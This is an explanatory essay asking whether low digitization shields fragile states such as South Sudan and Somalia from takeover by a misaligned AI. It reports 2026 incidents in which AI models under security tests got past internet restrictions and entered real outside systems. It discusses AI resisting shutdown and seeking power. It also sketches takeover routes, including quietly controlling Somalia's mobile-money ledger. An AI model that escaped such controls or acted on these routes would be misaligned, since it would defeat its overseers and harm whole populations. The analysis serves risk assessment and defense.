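# Does low digitization protect fragile states from AI takeover or leave them defenseless?

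## What are the two claims about fragile states and AI takeover?

A fragile state, such as South Sudan, is one whose government cannot reliably control its territory, provide basic services or absorb shocks. The extreme case is a collapsed state, such as Somalia in the 1990s, which had no functioning central government. Some people expect such countries to be hard for a hostile AI to take over, because so little in them runs on computers. Others expect them to be easy to take over, because nobody there could find the AI or get rid of it.

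Digitization is how far a society's services, records, payments, infrastructure and armed forces run on networked computers. Estonia is among the most digitized countries, and Estonians use a state-issued digital identity to file taxes, sign contracts and vote. South Sudan is among the least digitized. Most people there have neither electricity at home nor an internet connection, and they buy and sell mostly in cash. Fragility and low digitization often go together, but one can change without the other. A country can digitize faster than it can build a working civil service. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) reports that internet access in Myanmar rose from less than 1 percent of the population in 2011 to roughly 44 percent by 2020.

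A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A system can become misaligned without anyone building malice into it, because developers train it with rewards that only imperfectly reflect what they want, and human raters sometimes approve of behavior they should have marked down. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and hard to reach once the system is shut down, so Abungu and colleagues expect that a capable system with the wrong goal might resist shutdown, acquire resources and eventually seek power.

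An AI takeover happens when a misaligned AI gains lasting control over a society and the people in it can no longer reverse this. An intrusion into a ministry's computers does not count if the staff can wipe the machines. A coup by a colonel with AI advisers does not count either, because a human ends up in charge.

### Few levers

Software acts on the world only through other things, or levers, such as a power grid, a payment system, a hired person, or an armed group. The few-levers claim is that a country with few networked systems gives an AI few levers to use.

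The best-developed support for the claim that low digitization protects fragile states comes from a report on a broader question, what would let an AI escape human control. The Loss of Control Playbook (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), published by the safety organization Apollo Research, found no consensus on which capabilities would be enough, or at what level. It therefore focuses on three conditions outside the system, which are deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is the job an AI does and the place where it does it. A model that transcribes an army's archives carries a different risk from one that works in the army's targeting system. Affordances are the resources and openings through which a system can affect the world, such as an email account or the ability to run code. Permissions are what its operators authorize it to do with them. A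 system that can read a social media site may lack permission to post there, and a system with permission still can't post without a connection to the site. A system's capabilities limit what it could do, and its access strongly affects how much of that it can do in practice.

Stix and colleagues do not apply this to whole countries, but it extends easily to them. An AI trying to run a highly digitized state could target a handful of systems, such as the national identity register or the interbank payment network. Each is potentially a single point of failure, a component whose loss can stop a whole system and whose capture can give an attacker control of it. An AI trying to run South Sudan would find no such central systems. It would have to work through thousands of officers, chiefs and traders, who already do by hand what Estonians do by computer, and most of whom it could not contact.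 Superior intelligence would be of limited use because it would not by itself give the AI a way to reach them.

The comparison fits permissions less well than affordances. The Playbook is mainly about access that operators grant to a system they have chosen to deploy, whereas a hostile AI from outside takes whatever access it can get. Stix and colleagues also expect that advanced systems may persuade poorly informed users to grant more access. A shortage of computers doesn't prevent this if people have phones.

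Published scenarios point to a further limit on the protection that low digitization offers. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Two involved the disruption of critical infrastructure. In one of these, taken from Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and recovery is slow even after people take the systems offline. A country whose ports run on paper might well avoid that disruption. It might also avoid much of the harm in the one cybersecurity scenario and the one economic disruption scenario. Of the other eight, two were engineered pandemics, one was a large-scale war, one was manipulation of people and four were human extinction. These categories describe outcomes, so they don't show how many of the scenarios require networks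 in the target country, though a pandemic plainly does not.

### Weak defenses

People who make the opposite claim can accept most of this. They argue that an AI can start with few levers of control, as long as it has a foothold, meaning a first position inside a society (a compromised network, some money, a few paid helpers), and time to widen its control from there.

In a well-run state, an AI intruder has to hide from auditors, bank supervisors, journalists, and a computer emergency response team (CERT), which detects and handles cyber incidents for a country or organization. In a fragile state, these people may not exist or may not have been paid for months. Unexplained payments and contradictory orders are also ordinary there, so an AI's traces would not stand out. Even if someone noticed them, cutting the intruder off would require an authority that the banks, phone companies and army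 all obey, which a fragile state may lack. On this view, a small intrusion might persist and grow for years in a fragile state, while a well-run state might remove even a large one.

Abungu and colleagues, writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, come closest to making this case in print. They identify vulnerabilities that many countries of the Global South share, including weak state institutions, recurring armed conflict and high trust in technology, and describe six harms that highly capable AI could cause through them: a harsher economy, worse wars, more durable authoritarian rule, manipulation, cultural subordination and, through misalignment, mass death. In December 2024 they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated how people in its society were using AI. Regulators were short of expertise and money and had many other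 priorities, so any intervention might come too late. Blocking access would not be simple either, because users get around national firewalls with virtual private networks and the data centers that run a model may be in another country.

Abungu and colleagues make two points that weaken the few-levers claim. First, survey respondents in Brazil, India and South Africa reported more trust in AI than respondents in richer countries did, which would help an AI system that works by persuasion. Second, advanced technology can reach a war in a country that has no industry to produce it. Observers have accused Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates of supplying drones and weapons to the sides fighting in Sudan, and Abungu and colleagues expect states with highly capable AI weapons to do the same.

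The paper presents arguments but no measurements. It also covers more than 130 countries, including India and Brazil, which are not fragile in the sense used above. A bigger problem for the weak-defenses claim is that Abungu and colleagues connect weak institutions mainly with repression by human rulers. They describe misalignment as a danger to everyone, and add that mass death would be particularly unjust in countries that neither built the technology nor gained most from it. Readers have to assemble the full argument, that a misaligned AI would last longer where institutions are weak, from different sections of the paper.

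Few others discuss poor or fragile states. Stix and colleagues, for example, treat the United States as the default setting for loss-of-control scenarios. Among the exceptions, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) suggests that governments worn down by long wars may give AI more roles. A short forum post, *AI-enabled coups will happen first in developing countries*, predicts AI-backed seizures of power in countries that use frontier AI without producing it and cannot reverse their dependence. It expects companies, foreign governments and small domestic groups to seize power, rather than a misaligned AI. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* is about development, but it also covers state capacity and expects AI to help well-governed countries while possibly making extractive governments worse.

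None of these authors has measured whether fragile states are more or less likely to lose control to an AI. The available evidence consists of analogies to cyberattacks, state collapse, historical conquest and Ukraine's wartime cyber defense, and how far each one holds is open to dispute.

### The incidents of 2026

Until recently, the AI intruder in both claims was hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing security tests got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and entered parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and describes the models' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the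 company then searched 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached the internet and entered the real systems of three outside organizations. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that a British safety evaluation had found agents built on both companies' models taking unauthorized actions online.

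No model took over a country or tried to in these incidents, and Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic had wrongly told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, and for most of each run they treated the real systems they met as part of the exercise. The incidents do show that current agents can gain a foothold in systems that nobody meant them to touch.

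They also give reason to doubt that digitized societies would notice such activity. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had detected it. Both ran live systems on the open internet and presumably had more people to monitor them than a ministry in Juba has. OpenAI adds that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities, so the next such agent may not belong to a company that investigates afterwards.

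### A simple model

The two claims are about different stages of the same process, and a short formula puts them together:

chance of lasting control = e × (1 − d × r)

Here e is exposure, the chance that an AI that tries to gain a foothold succeeds. The chance of timely detection is d, where detection means that people notice the foothold and recognize what is behind it while they can still remove it. The chance that they then cut off or dislodge the AI is r. A society gets rid of the AI only if it does both, which has probability d × r. Otherwise the foothold stays and, in this simple picture, grows into lasting control. The few-levers claim is about e, and the weak-defenses claim is about d and r.

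Every number in the table is invented, to show how the parts interact.

| Invented case | e | d | r | Chance of lasting control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digitized state | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.112 |
| Fragile state | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.137 |
| Fragile state with much better detection | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.110 |
| Digitized state with mediocre defenses | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.300 |

In the first row, the digitized state detects and removes a foothold with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so 28 percent of footholds last, and its risk of a lasting foothold is 0.40 × 0.28 = 0.112. The fragile state is far less exposed, but its defenses work only 9 percent of the time, so its risk is slightly higher, at 0.15 × 0.91 = 0.137. The two risks would be equal if the fragile state's exposure were 0.112 / 0.91 = 0.123. With those defenses, it is safer only if its exposure is less than a third of the digitized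 state's.

The result depends heavily on how good the digitized state's defenses are. Against a fragile state at 0.137, a digitized state with an exposure of 0.40 is safer only if d × r is above about 0.66, for instance if detection and removal each succeed more than 81 percent of the time. Nobody knows whether any country could manage that against a capable AI, and the two organizations that had noticed nothing are a small reason to doubt it. In the last row, where detection and removal each succeed half the time, the digitized state is more than twice as likely to succumb as the fragile one. If an AI were so capable that no society could detect or remove it, only exposure would matter, and the few-levers claim would be right.

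Among other simplifications, the model treats control as something an AI either has or lacks, whereas *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on detecting loss of control from open sources, describes control as a matter of degree. Stix and colleagues likewise distinguish minor deviations, "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain at great cost, and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and extends to all of humanity. A lasting takeover of one small country does not fit neatly into any of these three categories.

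The terms e, d and r also depend on each other. The networks that raise a country's exposure also carry the records in which investigators find intruders. They may also make removal harder. *Signals in the Noise*, drawing on earlier work by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that loss of control may be difficult to reverse once a society has widely integrated AI systems. A society that has kept its manual fallback, the ability to run a service by hand or on paper, can switch off a suspect system without losing the service. That would make r higher in some poor countries than one would expect from their institutions.

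The formula covers a single attempt. Over ten independent attempts with the same invented numbers, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 70 percent for the digitized state and 77 percent for the fragile one, so the difference between them is small compared with either total. An AI would also choose where to try. It might pass over a poor country because it has little to gain there, or pick one because nobody is watching, and e doesn't account for either motive. The formula also omits influences from outside the country. Foreign specialists can improve a fragile state's chances of detecting and removing an AI, and an AI that had already taken power in a large country could put pressure on South Sudan without any foothold inside it.

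## Do fewer networked systems give an AI less to seize?

Past cyberattacks are the best evidence on whether fewer networked systems give an AI less to seize. To gain power over a society through its computers, an attacker must be able to reach a system that controls something important, such as electricity or army pay. People must also be unable to work without that system, or they can switch it off and carry on. If any of these conditions is missing, the attack fails or is only a nuisance.

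Low digitization can give an AI less to seize in three ways. Nobody can reach a land registry from abroad if it is kept in paper ledgers. If a ministry uses its internet-connected computers only to type letters, an intruder can read the letters but can't use the computers to move money or soldiers. A clinic may keep its patient records in a database, but if an AI seized it, the older nurses would still know how to run the card index it replaced.

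An AI that wrecks a system such as a payment network harms the country without gaining control over anyone. To gain control, it would have to keep the network running on its own terms, and people would have to keep using it, which they could refuse to do if they were able to return to cash.

### North Korea's high score

The best-known attempt to put numbers on this idea is Clarke and Knake's *Cyber War* (2010), which scores five countries on their ability to attack, their ability to defend and their lack of dependence on networks. A country that relies less on networks scores higher on the third measure.

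| Country | Offense | Lack of dependence | Defense | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 2 | 9 | 7 | 18 |
| Russia | 7 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| China | 5 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Iran | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| United States | 8 | 2 | 1 | 11 |

The United States ranks last despite having the strongest offense. North Korea has the weakest offense but ranks first because, according to Foreign Policy's *Cyber Fail*, little there needs a connection to keep working. Bruce Schneier argued in *Book Review* that North Korea would gain from an exchange of cyberattacks because it would inflict far more damage than it suffered.

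These scores are the authors' judgments, and the totals depend on giving the three columns equal weight. Without the dependence column, North Korea would have 9 points, the same as the United States, while Russia and China would each have 11. But a country's ability to attack others does little to protect it from a hostile AI, so the column to leave out when assessing AI takeover is offense. North Korea then has 16 points, China 10, Russia 9, Iran 8 and the United States 3.

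A fragile state might match North Korea's 9 for lack of dependence, but hardly its 7 for defense. If it scored 1 for defense, as the United States did, its total would be 10, the same as China's. So even by Clarke and Knake's generous scoring, low dependence raises a badly defended country only to the middle of the table.

North Korea's defense score reflects a strong state. *Finding Effective Responses Against Cyber Attacks for Divided Nations* (Park 2015), a thesis by a South Korean air force captain, describes a domestic intranet that the government keeps separate from the internet, a mobile network without internet access, and a home-made operating system that makes it easy to monitor users. The thesis cites Korea University researchers who found that the past attacks on North Korea they studied had all hit its outward-facing propaganda websites, defacing them or taking them offline temporarily.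 In South Korea, 98 percent of businesses with more than ten employees were online. The governments of South Sudan and Somalia have never had anything like North Korea's control over who connects to what.

Even this isolation has gaps. Park notes that North Korea imports much of its hardware from China and that the equipment can arrive with vulnerabilities, so a network cut off from the internet isn't completely secure. *North Korea's Evolving Cyber Strategies* credits the country's limited connections with protecting its infrastructure from reprisals, but those connections run mainly through China, with a newer link through Russia. According to Good Authority, North Korea suffered massive network outages after the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, which the United States blamed on Pyongyang, although who caused the outages remains unclear. Because so few North Koreans are online, the outages presumably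 disrupted daily life less than similar ones in Seoul would have.

Other rankings put North Korea much lower. Kevin Coleman's 2009 scores, which Park reproduces, gave the United States and China 4.0 each and North Korea 3.6, but did not rate dependence. A Harvard index that measured seven kinds of national objective placed North Korea near the middle on most metrics, according to The Record's *Harvard researchers say these countries have the greatest cybersecurity skills* (2020). The International Institute for Strategic Studies placed it in the lowest of three tiers, alongside Indonesia and Malaysia, though experts who spoke to NK News considered this too low. These rankings mostly measure a country's cyber capabilities. Clarke and Knake also assessed what others could do to a country through its computers, and only that bears on its exposure.

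*Cyber War* has a mixed reputation as evidence. A Wired review quoted on the Berkman Klein Center's page for the book complained that anyone could debunk much of Clarke's evidence with a Google search. The book's scores are best read as a clear statement, by people with experience in government, of the claim that fewer networked systems leave less to seize.

### Using digital tools and depending on them

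The number of networked systems doesn't measure whether people could manage without them. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider (2016) built an account of military power around that question in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare*. Digital technology makes armed forces far more effective but also gives enemies new ways to cripple them, which Schneider calls the capability-vulnerability paradox.

One of Schneider's examples is the radar of the SA-3, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile system. The analog version of the system has an advertised 0.5 probability of destroying its target. The digital upgrade has an advertised probability between 0.72 and 0.99, tracks more targets and needs less training to operate. But an enemy can attack its network connection to headquarters, its software and its hardware, which the owner often has to buy from outside suppliers, while the analog radar has little that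 a hacker can attack. Crews who train only on the automated digital version may also lose the skill to recognize false information on their screens and override it. In 2007, Israeli aircraft entered Syria without any reaction from its air defenses, and later reports suggested that a cyberattack had shut the defenses down.

Schneider sorts states by how much their armed forces rely on digital technology. Digitally independent states use almost none, and Schneider's examples are Cuba and Zimbabwe. Digitally enabled states, which include most countries, use it to work better but can still fight without it, while digitally dependent states can't. Schneider thought few if any countries were fully dependent in 2016, though the United States was heading there. In a shorter article in The National Interest, *America's Digital Dependency and the Capability/Vulnerability Paradox*, Schneider says dependent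 states differ from enabled ones in having kept no analog or hard-copy way of working.

Civilian systems have the same problem. On July 8, 2015, a faulty router grounded 1,200 United Airlines flights, and a software configuration error stopped trading on the New York Stock Exchange for four hours. Neither failure involved an attacker. An airline that still knew how to dispatch its aircraft on paper would have kept more of them flying.

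Schneider's scheme is less reassuring about fragile states than the example of Zimbabwe suggests. Independence was rarely a deliberate strategy, and usually resulted from a lack of money or need. Schneider's chart of capability against vulnerability includes "digitally incompetent" states, which have little digital capability but are still highly vulnerable. A government that has bought a few systems and cannot maintain them belongs in this group. Schneider also rates independent states as the least likely to win a conventional war, so an army that no hacker can disable may still lose to one with better weapons.

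### The attack on Ukraine's grid

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, intruders attacked three regional power distribution companies in Ukraine within about half an hour, cutting power to around 225,000 customers. At the first, Prykarpattyaoblenergo in western Ukraine, an operator watched his cursor move by itself and open the circuit breakers at one substation after another. He couldn't regain control of the mouse, and the intruders then logged him out.

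*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) describes how the attack was carried out. Months earlier, the attackers had emailed power company staff Microsoft Office documents that installed malicious software called BlackEnergy 3. They stole passwords, used them to enter the control networks through the companies' remote-access connections, and studied how each company ran its grid. On the day of the attack, they opened the breakers with the operators' own tools. They also corrupted the devices that carry commands to the substations, so that operators could not close the breakers from the control room. They wiped computers, and they flooded a call center with calls so that customers couldn't report the blackout.

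The companies had lost remote control, but the lines and transformers were undamaged. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within one to six hours. But Zetter (2016), in Wired's *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid*, reported that the control systems were still not fully working more than two months later and that staff were operating breakers manually.

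The attackers could reach systems that controlled something important. The companies were able to restore power because their staff could do the job without computers. Zetter pointed out that many American grid control systems have no manual backup, so restoring power after a similar attack could be much harder there. On such a grid, a substation may have no staff nearby, and its technicians may never have switched it by hand. In 2016, American senators responded to the Ukrainian case with a bill to study analog and human-operated backups for the grid, and Congress passed a version of it in 2019.

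Hand switching helps only if the equipment still works. In the 2007 Aurora test, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a large diesel generator by sending commands that opened and closed its breakers at the wrong moments. An AI that wanted to do lasting damage could try the same thing.

Switching a grid by hand also takes a working utility. The Ukrainian companies had crews, vehicles, fuel and people who knew the equipment. Vanuatu's civil servants also had a fallback when an attack in 2022 forced them to return to paper. A power company that hasn't paid its technicians for a year may have neither the automation nor the crews. In South Sudan, a blackout would at least take little from most people, because few homes have electricity. The Ukrainian grid was what Schneider would call digitally enabled, and its resilience came from skills the companies had kept. The Ukrainian case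 is therefore better evidence for keeping a manual fallback than for having few computers.

### Would unplugging be enough?

One hopeful argument extends the lesson of the Ukrainian grid to human survival. It holds that a superintelligence could empty bank accounts, corrupt records and shut down anything with a processor, but that people could disconnect their machines and survive, though they would be poorer. People lived without computers for thousands of years, crops grow without software, and an AI has no hands. On this view, the least digitized societies would be the safest because they would have the least to give up.

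The argument assumes that an AI needs networked physical systems to affect the physical world. The people who attacked Ukraine's grid did depend on such systems, and could do nothing more once the crews took over, but a capable AI has other routes. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) describes an AI that emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know who the customer is to mix what arrives. The AI in this scenario uses ordinary commercial services and controls no factory or robot.

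The scenario is speculative and barely addresses how hard it is to make new biology work outside a good laboratory. But a pandemic can spread through a country without computer networks, and the least digitized countries usually have the fewest doctors.

So the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that an AI can't use machines people have disconnected. Survival is also a lower standard than freedom from takeover, because people can survive for a long time under a ruler they can't remove.

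### When attacks become cheap

Much of the evidence that poorly networked countries are safer may have another explanation. Skilled attackers are scarce, and they spend their time elsewhere because a poor ministry has little worth stealing. If that is why these countries have suffered less, they could lose their safety if attackers became interested in them, even if they connected no new computers.

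Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, used this reasoning to explain why most internet users escape serious harm despite their weak security. An attacker who wants to make money will pick a target only if

chance of success × reward > cost of the attack

Many people are safe even if they have an easy password, because an attacker would spend more on finding out what it protects and turning that into cash than the attack would bring in.

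AI can make poorer targets worth attacking by lowering the cost of an attack. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares ten human professionals with several AI agents at finding weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent did better than nine of the ten humans, and one version of it cost about $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional. Suppose that a provincial ministry would pay a $10,000 ransom and that a forty-hour attack has a 10 percent chance of getting it, for an expected reward of $1,000. At $60 an hour, the attack would cost $2,400, so a criminal would leave the ministry alone. With AI at $18 an hour, it would cost $720, and the ministry becomes worth attacking. The ransom, the odds and the forty hours are invented, but cheaper labor makes an attack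 more profitable whatever their values.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Unlock New Paths to Monetizing Exploits*, add that language models make it worthwhile to search less widely used software for flaws. Human experts look for a rare flaw in a product with millions of users, because only a large number of victims justifies the effort. A model can look for easy flaws in thousands of products with only a few thousand users each. A payroll program that one contractor wrote for three African governments would be one such product. It may have been safe until now because no capable attacker had looked at it.

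The recorded cases are consistent with this, but few concern the poorest countries. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese group had used its Claude model over nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural systems. In November 2025, it described another Chinese operation, against about 30 organizations worldwide, in which Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented passwords that did not work. In February 2026, the Israeli company Gambit Security reported that a hacker had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies, some of which denied any breach.

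Amazon's security team described the most relevant campaign, also in February 2026. An attacker with limited skills had used commercial AI tools to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks, with clusters in regions including South Asia and West Africa. The attacker exploited weak passwords and management pages left open to the internet, and moved on to easier targets when one was well defended. One would expect low-effort attacks to spread this way, with victims chosen because they are poorly defended, not because they are wealthy.

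Direct evidence of AI-assisted attacks on low-income governments is thin, since Vietnam and Mexico are middle-income countries and Amazon did not name the victims it found. This may be partly because such attacks are usually discovered when an AI company examines its own users or a security firm is protecting a client, and few ministries in the poorest countries hire security firms. Hackers were already targeting low-income governments before AI. Malawi stopped issuing passports in early 2024, and its president told parliament that hackers had broken into the immigration service's system and demanded a ransom.

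Cheap attacks endanger ministries that were safe only because they weren't worth attackers' time. But if a ministry's computers control nothing, an attacker who breaks in for $7 gains no more power over the country than one who paid $7,000. A misaligned AI might care little about ransom but value a neglected server as a place to run or hide, which would make some poor targets more attractive to it than they are to criminals.

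### Few systems or well-kept ones

A country's few networked systems can still be easy to break into. Poor organizations often run old, unpatched software. Some of it is pirated, and pirated copies may not receive security fixes. BSA, a trade group of software companies, estimated that about nine in ten programs installed in Libya and Zimbabwe in 2017 were unlicensed, though it has an interest in high figures.

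Old flaws are the easiest for an AI to exploit because descriptions of them have already been published. In *LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-Day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, now long out of date, 15 known flaws. It exploited 87 percent of them with the published descriptions and 7 percent without. A well-run organization installs the fix soon after a description appears, but one with nobody to install it may stay vulnerable for years.

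A second short formula shows how the number of systems and their upkeep combine. If a country has n systems and an attacker has a chance p of entering each one, the chance of entering at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a digitized state has 1,000 well-kept systems, each with a 0.1 percent chance of being open to the attacker, the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of getting into at least one. If a fragile state has 20 neglected systems, each with a 10 percent chance of being open, that chance is about 88 percent. These numbers are again invented, and real systems are not independent, since one flaw in shared software can open hundreds of them at once. But the example shows that a country can have a fiftieth as many systems and still be easier to enter.

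AI could also help with upkeep by finding flaws and writing fixes cheaply, but someone still has to install the fixes and notice when they break something. Calderaro and Craig compared countries and found that a country's own production of scientific and technical knowledge appeared to be a key driver of its cybersecurity capacity. They recommended that policymakers strengthen this production in newly connected countries, which would be hard in a war-damaged state whose engineers have emigrated.

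Low digitization therefore does little to keep an AI out of the systems a country has. It protects the country mainly by limiting what an AI gains once inside, since those systems may control little, or people may be able to manage without them. The amount of protection depends on which systems the country has. A government may have only 20, but if one of them carries most of the country's payments, as mobile money does in Somalia, an AI could do serious harm by seizing that one alone.

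## How digital are fragile states in practice?

Internet use in the poorest countries is as low as the few-levers claim assumes. *Facts and Figures 2026*, a report by the United Nations agency for digital technologies (ITU, 2026), estimates that 32 percent of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 93 percent in high-income countries. Of six well-known fragile states, only Haiti is above the low-income average.

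| Country | People using the internet | Year of estimate | Working-age people using generative AI, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti | 48% | 2024 | 8.5% |
| Somalia | 28% | 2024 | 7.6% |
| Sudan | 19% | 2017 | 7.6% |
| Yemen | 17% | 2019 | no estimate |
| Afghanistan | 16% | 2024 | 6.1% |
| South Sudan | 7% | 2019 | 7.6% |
| United States | 95% | 2024 | 31.3% |

The internet figures are ITU estimates, and half of those for the fragile states are old. The figure for Sudan is from six years before its current war began. War can raise or lower the true figure, because it slows network construction, but people who have fled their homes rely more on their phones.

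The AI figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which estimates use from the company's own software data and adjusts for internet access and population. They are least reliable for fragile states. Somalia, Sudan and South Sudan have the same figure, 7.6 percent, as five other East African countries, so Microsoft probably applied one regional estimate to all eight. In South Sudan, 7.6 percent of working-age people would be more than half the number of people online in 2019, which is hard to believe.

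*Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, by World Bank researchers Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), found a wider gap in visits to ChatGPT. In May 2025, internet users in high-income countries visited the site nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries. Since people in high-income countries are also about three times as likely to be online, the gap per person is closer to 150 times. The reasons are cost and skills. In the poorest countries, a five-gigabyte mobile data package costs more than 15 percent of an average person's budget, and fewer than 5 percent of people had basic digital skills in 2023.

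These numbers give some support to the claim that a hostile AI would have few levers in fragile states. If it had to reach South Sudanese citizens through their web browsers, it would reach very few of them.

### What the averages miss

Internet statistics measure how many people go online, but a government can run its payroll from one server even if most of its citizens are offline. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* found that management information systems, the software governments use to keep records such as budgets and staff files, are widespread in countries at every income level, although AI is not. A ministry may have bought this software with donor money long before most of the people it serves had smartphones.

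The statistics also leave out services that work on basic phones. In low-income countries, 57 percent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone, far more than use the internet. Phone companies in much of Africa let customers send money by dialing a short code, which needs a signal but no internet connection. AI can also reach people through basic phones. The World Bank describes a mathematics tutor in Ghana, Rori, that teaches children by text message.

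Many poor countries adopted digital services without first building the older ones. Richer countries had bank branches, checks and paper registers before they had computers, and some of these remain as a manual fallback. Where a phone company set up the first payment system most people used, cash may be the only fallback. Almost 190 million adults in low- and middle-income countries had mobile money as their only formal financial account in 2024, according to *The State of the Industry Report 2026* by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association.

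A country can therefore use little digital technology and still depend heavily on one piece of it.

### Somalia's mobile money

Somalia is the clearest example. Its central government collapsed in 1991, and people went on printing shillings without it. Over 95 percent of the shilling notes in circulation are counterfeit, according to ITWeb Africa's *Hormuud Telecom secures Somalia’s first ever mobile money licence*. Phone companies offered a better way to pay. Hormuud, the largest of them, launched EVC Plus in 2011. A customer dials a code, and Hormuud transfers dollars from that customer's account to someone else's in its own ledger. The World Bank's *A game changer* describes Somali mobile money as a virtual, dollarized currency.

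A World Bank study published in 2018 found that almost three-quarters of Somalis aged 16 and over used mobile money, and that it had overtaken cash (Owuor, *Mobile money transfers have taken off in Somalia but there are risks*). TechAfrica News (2020) reported that, before the pandemic, the share of users was over 80 percent in towns and about 55 percent in the countryside. Somalis were making about 155 million transfers a month, worth $2.7 billion, or roughly $17 each. These figures are getting old, though Somali news sites were still quoting them in 2025.

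Somalia is one of the least digitized countries in the world by internet use, but its payments are more digitized than those in Germany, where people still made about half of their everyday purchases in cash in 2023.

Several companies share the Somali phone market. In June 2020, Hormuud had 41 percent, Nationlink 16 percent and Telcom almost 15 percent, according to Connecting Africa's *Somalis using mobile money more, but sending smaller amounts*. Payments are much more concentrated. Hormuud told Connecting Africa that more than 90 percent of mobile money users choose its service, EVC Plus. The company has an interest in reporting a high figure, and this one can hardly be true of Somaliland, the breakaway north, where most people use a rival service called Zaad. But even if the true share is much lower, one company's ledger holds much of the money people use day to day in southern and central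 Somalia. Hiiraan Online's *Hormuud's EVC Plus earns GSMA re-certification* reported more than 4.5 million EVC Plus users in August 2025.

An AI that gained full control of that ledger could see who pays whom, which in Somalia reveals a lot about who employs, supports and commands whom. It could freeze the account of a trader, a journalist or a militia's paymaster. It could credit its helpers with dollars that Hormuud does not have, at least until too many of them tried to withdraw cash. If it also got into Hormuud's phone network, it could locate customers, read or block their text messages, and send messages in other people's names.

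Its reach would extend to money from abroad. Many Somalis live on transfers from relatives overseas, which a Hormuud representative put at about 23 percent of GDP. Much of this money travels through hawala, an old network of brokers who settle debts among themselves without moving cash across borders. Hormuud's chairman said in Quartz's *Somalia changed the face of money transfers worldwide* that up to 45 percent of Somali hawala agents do business through EVC Plus. Aid also arrives by phone, through the government's Baxnaano program for poor households.

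This would not by itself amount to control of Somalia. Hormuud's engineers could shut down the servers, shopkeepers could refuse electronic dollars, and customers could switch to other companies or to dollar bills, although small bills are scarce and the shilling is barely usable. An AI that emptied accounts would also lose its leverage, because people would stop trusting the service within days. It could gain more by interfering with a few hundred important accounts and leaving nearly everyone else's money alone. Customers would find this kind of abuse hardest to notice, and most would have little reason to stop using the service.

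The security of this ledger depends mainly on Hormuud. ITWeb Africa's *Hormuud Telecom launches Somalia’s first mobile money application* reported that Somalia's central bank issued its first mobile money license, to Hormuud, in February 2021. The service had been running for about a decade by then. Hormuud has also held a GSMA certificate, which covers customer safeguards and resilience, since 2022. A profitable company with a reputation to protect may well secure its systems better than a Somali ministry would, but Somalia has little backup if Hormuud fails.

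Common measures of a country's resilience do not capture this kind of concentration, where most of a country's money is kept in one ledger. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that tracks the health of national networks, rates the diversity of Somalia's international connections as "very good" because the country has more than two. It also counts 21 active networks and two data centers there.

### Sudan's blackout

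In early February 2024, ten months into the war between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, the networks of the country's three main phone companies failed. MTN and Sudani went down on February 2, and when Zain followed a few days later, nearly the whole country lost phone and internet service.

Industry sources told Reuters that the RSF was responsible for the outage, and most outside observers agreed, though the RSF denied it. Its fighters held the parts of Khartoum where the companies kept their data centers, so they could switch the equipment off without hacking it. They reportedly did so to force the companies to restore service in Darfur, an RSF stronghold that had been largely cut off for months. Service returned to army-held cities in the north and east over the following days and weeks, but much of Khartoum, Darfur and Kordofan stayed offline for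 months. Rights groups estimated that close to 30 million people had no connection for more than a month.

Payments stopped along with phone calls. The war had closed most banks and made cash scarce, so people relied on Bankak, the Bank of Khartoum's phone app, to buy food and receive money from relatives abroad. Many volunteer-run communal kitchens in Khartoum closed because they bought their supplies with donations sent through the app. Aid agencies lost touch with their staff and could not coordinate convoys.

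Fewer than one in five Sudanese were online in the last official estimate, but many who had never used the app relied on it indirectly because they ate at kitchens that depended on it.

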